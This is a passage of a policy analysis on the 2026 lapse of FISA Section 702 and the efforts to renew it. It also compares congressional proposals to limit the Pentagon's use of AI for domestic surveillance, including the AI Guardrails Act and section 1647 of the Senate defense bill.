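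Congress then extended the program for 45 days without changes, with the House voting 261–111. Wyden agreed to back the extension in return for help in making a secret FISA Court opinion public. The opinion, dated March 17, accompanied the court's approval of another year of surveillance. Wyden had been warning colleagues that the agencies were abusing the program under a "secret interpretation" of the law. Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Mark Warner, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to release the opinion within 15 days.

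The two senators could only ask, so early reports were wrong to describe this as a guarantee. As of June 22, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the government had published the opinion, which was still secret in early December. Members of Congress could read a classified copy, so the delay mainly kept the public and outside experts from judging Wyden's warning before the June votes.

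### June: Pulte turns Democrats against an extension

On June 5 the Senate blocked a further extension, 47–52. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) lists the seven Republicans who voted with Democrats: Lee, Paul, Missouri's Josh Hawley and Eric Schmitt, Florida's Rick Scott, Louisiana's John Kennedy and Alabama's Tommy Tuberville. "No warrant to protect Americans? No FISA," Lee wrote. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only Democrat in favor. Had all seven Republicans voted for the extension, the motion would still have had only 54 votes, and such motions normally need 60.

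The House rejected a short extension on June 11 by 198–218. According to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), 19 Republicans voted no and seven Democrats voted yes, so 191 Republicans supported the extension and 199 Democrats opposed it. Biggs was among the 15 members who didn't vote. The Republican dissenters did matter in this vote, because supporters would have outnumbered opponents 217–199 if all 19 had switched.

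Most Republican dissenters whose reasons are known wanted a warrant requirement. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, for example, objected that the FBI could search for Americans without a warrant. Democrats' reasons were more mixed. Many had supported a warrant requirement for years, but 147 House Democrats voted in 2024 for RISAA, which did not include one, and only seven voted for the extension in June.

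The main new factor was Pulte, a federal housing finance regulator who was due to take over as intelligence chief on June 19. The Director of National Intelligence helps write the certifications and search rules that govern Section 702, and Himes said Pulte could in theory search for information about Americans himself. "It's a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old," he said. Jeffries told reporters that Democrats would return to negotiations only if Trump reversed the choice. Six weeks earlier, the House had passed the 45-day extension by a wide margin even though it also had no new safeguards, so opposition to extending the law unchanged can't explain the collapse by itself.

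The two objections overlap. Himes had defended internal approval and later review as adequate safeguards, but his alarm about Pulte suggests that they depend heavily on the person in charge. Supporters of a warrant want a judge involved for that reason. Someone could trust the system under a qualified director and still believe that no rules would make an unqualified one safe, but a warrant requirement would at least limit what that director could read.

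Hours after the House vote, Trump said he would nominate Jay Clayton, the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, as permanent director. Pulte served only briefly before the Senate confirmed Clayton. Silverio reports that Democratic senators Schumer, Warren and Chris Murphy of Connecticut said in July that they wouldn't support renewal under Clayton either.

### Why collection continued after June 12

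Transition rules in the 2008 law keep existing orders and directives in force until they expire. The FISA Court had approved the program in March for one year, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027, and the court can still supervise it.

Legislators described the legal position as less secure than it was. Crawford said that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits, but under the 2008 law that protection still applies to existing directives. Himes said that nobody had tested the continuation in court, which was true of this law, but there was a close precedent. In 2008 the FISA Court held that it could still enforce a directive issued under an earlier surveillance law, the Protect America Act, after that law had expired. The two laws have similarly worded transition rules. The appeals court upheld the result without ruling on the effect of the expiry, which leaves some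 room for a challenge.

The remaining risk for a company is therefore fairly small, whether it refuses a directive or complies. If it refuses, the government can ask the FISA Court to compel it and then to hold it in contempt. If it complies and a court later reads the transition rules more narrowly, customers could try to sue it for improperly disclosing their messages.

Unless Congress passes a new law before the practical cutoff in March, the government would then generally need an individual order and probable cause for each target. Many of the roughly 350,000 Section 702 targets would not qualify because they are neither foreign powers nor agents of foreign powers. On June 6, Cotton and Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, had already asked the administration to look for other ways to watch these targets and, if necessary,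 to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. That approach would leave Congress with less control than either side in the warrant debate had proposed.

### The attempt to renew Section 702 before Democrats take control

In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Politico that he wanted to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) before the new majorities took office in January. To stop the renewal, members who wanted a warrant requirement would have to vote against the whole defense bill, which nearly always passes.

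Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wants Congress to finish in the outgoing session, before his own party takes over, because "it's going to be a very different 702" early next year, Baratta reports. He told Politico that he had raised the matter with Thune and would rather "take the win that's on the table". Warner and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, also supported renewal without a warrant. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director wrote to Congress that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad.

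Wyden opposes renewal in the lame-duck session without major reforms. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports him saying that he had never felt so close to real reform and that the cause had a large following in both parties. Twenty-seven groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center, urged congressional leaders on November 12 to keep Section 702 out of the NDAA, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). The groups want a public debate, separate votes, a warrant requirement, and a ban on buying Americans' data from brokers.

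The timing partly supports their case. The new Congress will have about ten weeks before the court's approval expires, so waiting until January wouldn't by itself interrupt collection. But Trump would have to sign whatever a Democratic Congress passed, and his administration has asked for a renewal without changes. If he vetoed a bill with a warrant requirement, collection could end in March before the two sides reached a deal. Himes's approach avoids that risk but gives up the best chance of a warrant requirement.

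House and Senate negotiators hadn't decided whether to include Section 702 in the defense bill as of November 18, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on December 4, reports no later decision.

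## Limits on AI analysis in the defense and intelligence bills, 2023 to 2026

Supporters of Section 702 want to attach it to a defense bill that already contains a limit on the military's use of AI to monitor people in the United States. Senate Democrats began proposing such limits in March 2026, after the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over uses of Anthropic's models, including domestic mass surveillance. The Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee accepted a version in June, but the exceptions in that version may let the Pentagon do anything it already considers lawful.

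### The 2023 amendment on purchased data

Members had tried to use the defense bill to protect Americans' data before. In July 2023 Davidson and Jacobs proposed an amendment to stop the Defense Department from buying records about Americans that it would otherwise need a warrant, court order or subpoena to get. The House adopted it without a recorded vote, so few members had to take a public position. That December, House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final act, which extended Section 702 until April 2024.

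The amendment was narrower than the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act because it applied only to the Defense Department. But that department includes the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which were both buying data about Americans. Wyden delayed the confirmation of a new NSA director until the agency let him disclose that it was buying records of Americans' internet traffic, which can show what websites a person visits. He published the agency's acknowledgment in January 2024. The NSA said it did not buy location data from phones it knew to be in the United States.

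The yearly intelligence authorization acts haven't banned these purchases either. In one recent bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed barring contractors from collecting or selling location data from phones at intelligence sites, to protect the agencies' own staff. For other Americans' data, the agencies follow internal rules that ODNI issued in 2024, which require extra safeguards for sensitive data but no court order.

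### How a contract dispute reached Congress

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), an Arms Control Association article. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its products over six months.

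Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., alleging unlawful retaliation. MeriTalk reported that, as of June, a federal judge in California had temporarily stopped the Pentagon from applying the designation, while the appeals court in Washington had declined to pause it.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was already illegal. Anthropic replied that the government can lawfully buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

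The Pentagon's answer is right about only some kinds of surveillance, such as wiretapping people in the United States without legal authority, which is a crime. No general law forbids "mass surveillance" as such, and the Defense Intelligence Agency considered its warrantless purchases of location data lawful. The Pentagon would presumably also consider it lawful to analyze that data with AI. A vendor whose contract allows any lawful use couldn't object, so any limit would have to come from Congress or the courts.

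Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX agreed to let it use their technology on classified networks for all lawful purposes, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*.

In March, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, responded to the conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic by offering an amendment in the House Financial Services Committee to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology. The committee rejected it 16–25, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). The amendment would have protected a company's right to refuse, but the Pentagon could still have used a willing company's model for the same purpose.

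Senate Democrats tried to restrict the Pentagon directly. By March, Adam Schiff of California was considering using the defense bill to do so, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*. The bill suited this purpose because it already sets rules for the Pentagon.

### The AI Guardrails Act

Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) on March 17. It would restrict the Defense Department's use of AI in nuclear launches, autonomous weapons and surveillance. On surveillance, it would prohibit "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" individuals or groups in the United States with AI "without an individualized, articulable legal basis". The ban would apply to data from any source, so the department couldn't avoid it by buying records instead of collecting them.

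A second sentence would bar the department, even with a legal basis, from using AI solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as a peaceful protest, or the lawful exercise of other rights.

In Anna Reed's case, the bill would apply when the AI system searches for everyone in Chicago who resembles her. Before the search, the department would have no individual reason to suspect each of the several thousand people the system picked out. The bill would not stop the department from buying the location file, or an analyst from searching it without AI. This is consistent with Slotkin's 2024 vote against the purchase ban, since the military could keep acquiring data but would face limits on one way of using it.

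The bill doesn't define "individualized, articulable legal basis". The wording resembles the test for brief police stops, under which an officer must be able to point to specific facts that justify suspecting a person but doesn't need probable cause. If courts read the bill that way, the department would need some reason to suspect each person it profiled.

But the bill requires a legal basis rather than a factual one, so the Pentagon could argue that a general authority to gather intelligence is enough, provided it can explain how that authority applies to each person. The bill doesn't require a judge or even a senior official to approve the explanation, so the department's own lawyers would be the first to interpret the requirement. The word "solely" similarly weakens the ban on monitoring protected activities, because the department could cite a second purpose, such as protecting a nearby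 base from protesters.

The same wording could also obstruct ordinary security work. The bill has no exceptions for consent, emergencies or cybersecurity, all of which appear in the main warrant proposals. The department's software for detecting leaks and intruders on its own networks monitors many people in the United States, most of them under no suspicion. The department could argue that employees' consent provides an individual basis, but the bill leaves that unclear too. A definition would therefore help both the Pentagon and the people it might monitor.

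The defense secretary could waive the bill's limit on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time in extraordinary circumstances, but the waiver would not cover surveillance. Some criticism of the bill's loopholes therefore applies only to weapons, including the objection from John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict that Congress should have to vote to approve exceptions.

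Enforcement is a problem for both parts. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who studies military technology, asked in Responsible Statecraft what penalties personnel would face for violations, and Slotkin's bill sets none. Unlike the purchase ban that the House passed in 2024, the bill also wouldn't stop courts from accepting evidence that the government obtained by violating it.

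The bill would bind only the Defense Department, including the NSA. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security could run the same analysis on the same purchased data, even though they do more domestic policing. Slotkin described the Pentagon as the place to start. In her office's release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), she also presented the limits as compatible with winning an AI race against China. She accepted that existing law offers some protection from domestic mass surveillance, but argued for an explicit ban on using AI for it.

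### The competing Democratic bills

Three more proposals followed in June. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act on June 2, and Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act on June 8. The same day, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced the bill that became the main source of the committee's text.

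| Proposal | Rule for AI surveillance in the United States |
|---|---|
| Slotkin | The department needs an individualized legal basis |
| Gillibrand | Senior officials must approve it and notify Congress |
| Schiff | The department may not profile people solely for constitutionally protected activities or acquire personal data in violation of federal privacy protections |
| Senate defense bill, largely from Coons and Reed | The department must comply with existing law |

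NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* describes Gillibrand's bill as a bar on using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, but also reports that the bill includes surveillance among the "high-consequence" uses that senior defense officials could approve. In practice, that looks more like a permission system than a ban. González objected that the approval could come from Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense and former Uber executive who has strongly advocated for military AI.

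Gillibrand's notification rule has an advantage over Slotkin's bill, because Congress would be told about a surveillance program instead of having to discover it. Her bill would also make it department policy that AI may support human judgment in decisions about domestic surveillance but not replace it. That would keep a person involved but wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of people the department could monitor.

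Schiff's bill would extend its limits to the logistics, intelligence and operational support that the Defense Department gives other federal agencies, according to MeriTalk. Homeland Security, for instance, couldn't avoid the limits by asking the military to do the profiling, though it could still use its own AI system. Schiff also proposed confidential channels for personnel to report misuse or civil-liberties violations. These would help with enforcement because people profiled by an AI system will rarely find out.

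His rule on acquiring data depends on what federal privacy law already prohibits, so it would not close the gap Anthropic described. Of the Democratic proposals, Slotkin's would restrict the analysis of purchased data most directly.

### What the Senate committee adopted

The Armed Services Committee finished its defense bill on June 10. The Republican majority accepted the AI language into the base text, the draft the committee works from. According to Liang, that language largely followed the Coons–Reed bill and took substantial portions from another bill by Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat in the House.

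The surveillance limit is in section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). It covers the same four activities as Slotkin's bill, from monitoring to targeting, and adds the collection, querying and analysis of information about people in the United States. It also keeps her rule that the data's origin doesn't matter. But the committee replaced her test with three references to other law:

- The ban gives way to anything that another statute provides.
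- It covers the collection, querying and analysis of information only where the Constitution doesn't otherwise permit them.
- It exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law".

Together, these come close to banning only what is already illegal. If the Pentagon may lawfully buy and analyze a location file, the last exception would let it use AI for the analysis, and the rule about the data's origin would add little. The committee also left out Slotkin's separate protection for First Amendment activities.

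A later subsection may narrow the ban much further, because it applies the section's requirements only to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. On that reading, the ban would hardly ever cover surveillance. A system that profiled Chicago residents from their phone locations, for example, would normally fall into neither category.

The exclusion is explicit, so the narrow reading seems more likely to prevail unless Congress rewrites it. But two provisions of Section 1647 could support a broader reading. One requires privacy assessments for AI that uses records protected by the Privacy Act. The other exempts non-weapon systems from several of the section's rules but not from the surveillance ban. That exemption would be unnecessary if the whole section covered only weapons and targeting, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make parts of a law redundant.

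Liang judged the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. The standard the Pentagon would have to meet is less specific, but the committee listed more activities than Slotkin did. Another weakness is that the committee's text mostly refers back to existing law, which is close to the Pentagon's own position in the dispute with Anthropic. Slotkin's bill would add a condition to that law.

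Senator Elissa Slotkin's office announced that the committee had included her AI Guardrails Act and that AI could not "be used to spy on the American people". The section addresses the same three subjects as her bill, but its surveillance language doesn't support so broad a claim. The section would also require the defense secretary to report to Congress every year until 2037, though the reports might cover only weapons and targeting.

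### The House bill and the votes

Section 1524 of the House Armed Services Committee's bill, H.R. 8800, directs the Pentagon to review its policies on autonomous weapons and AI systems for targeting or planning, according to Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. Liang found that the House text left more to the Pentagon's judgment than the Senate text. A review of weapons policy would not by itself restrict the profiling of Americans.

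The committee votes reveal little about support for AI limits. The House committee approved its bill 44–12 in early June, with only Democrats opposed, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026). Members had debated more than 900 amendments in 14 hours. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) describes politically charged debates over the Iran war and Pentagon acquisition. The committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* objects to the war and to the bill's $1.15 trillion total.

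Slotkin voted against the Senate committee's bill, even though she said it contained her AI act. She cited its cost and its failure to address the Iran war, and left open whether she would support it on the Senate floor. It would be wrong to count her vote as opposition to AI limits, and nearly as misleading to count every Republican vote for the bill as support for them.

### Where Republicans stood

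The clearest sign that Republicans accepted the limits is that they were in the Senate committee's base text. Before the committee met, Slotkin told NOTUS that this meant both parties agreed and the limits weren't controversial. But the language may require little or no change in surveillance. Republicans were also willing to restrict the Pentagon inside the country only up to a point, since they voted along party lines to defeat Slotkin's attempt to bar Trump from using the military to interfere in elections.

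Some Republicans expressed related concerns, though these did not amount to support for a limit on domestic surveillance. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, called the administration's treatment of Anthropic "sophomoric", according to Axios. Cotton, who supports renewing Section 702, worked with Kelly on a provision to study whether AI erodes soldiers' skills. Vice President JD Vance urged Air Force Academy graduates to guard their role as decision-makers in war.

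Hegseth took the firmest position against restrictions. He said in January that the department would judge AI models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Because Congress can change which uses are lawful, his objection is a stronger argument against a vendor's contract terms than against legislation.

Lee, Paul and Davidson led Republican efforts to restrict data purchases or searches, but they introduced none of these AI bills and do not appear to have taken a public position on them. Lee's broader surveillance bill would limit AI only indirectly, by restricting the data available to it.

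According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its defense bill by mid-October, while the Senate text used in the comparison was still the committee's version. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put strong limits in the final act. Negotiators could strengthen, keep or drop the Senate's surveillance language, as their predecessors dropped the Davidson–Jacobs amendment in 2023. On June 5, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, the policy that much of the Senate text would put into law.
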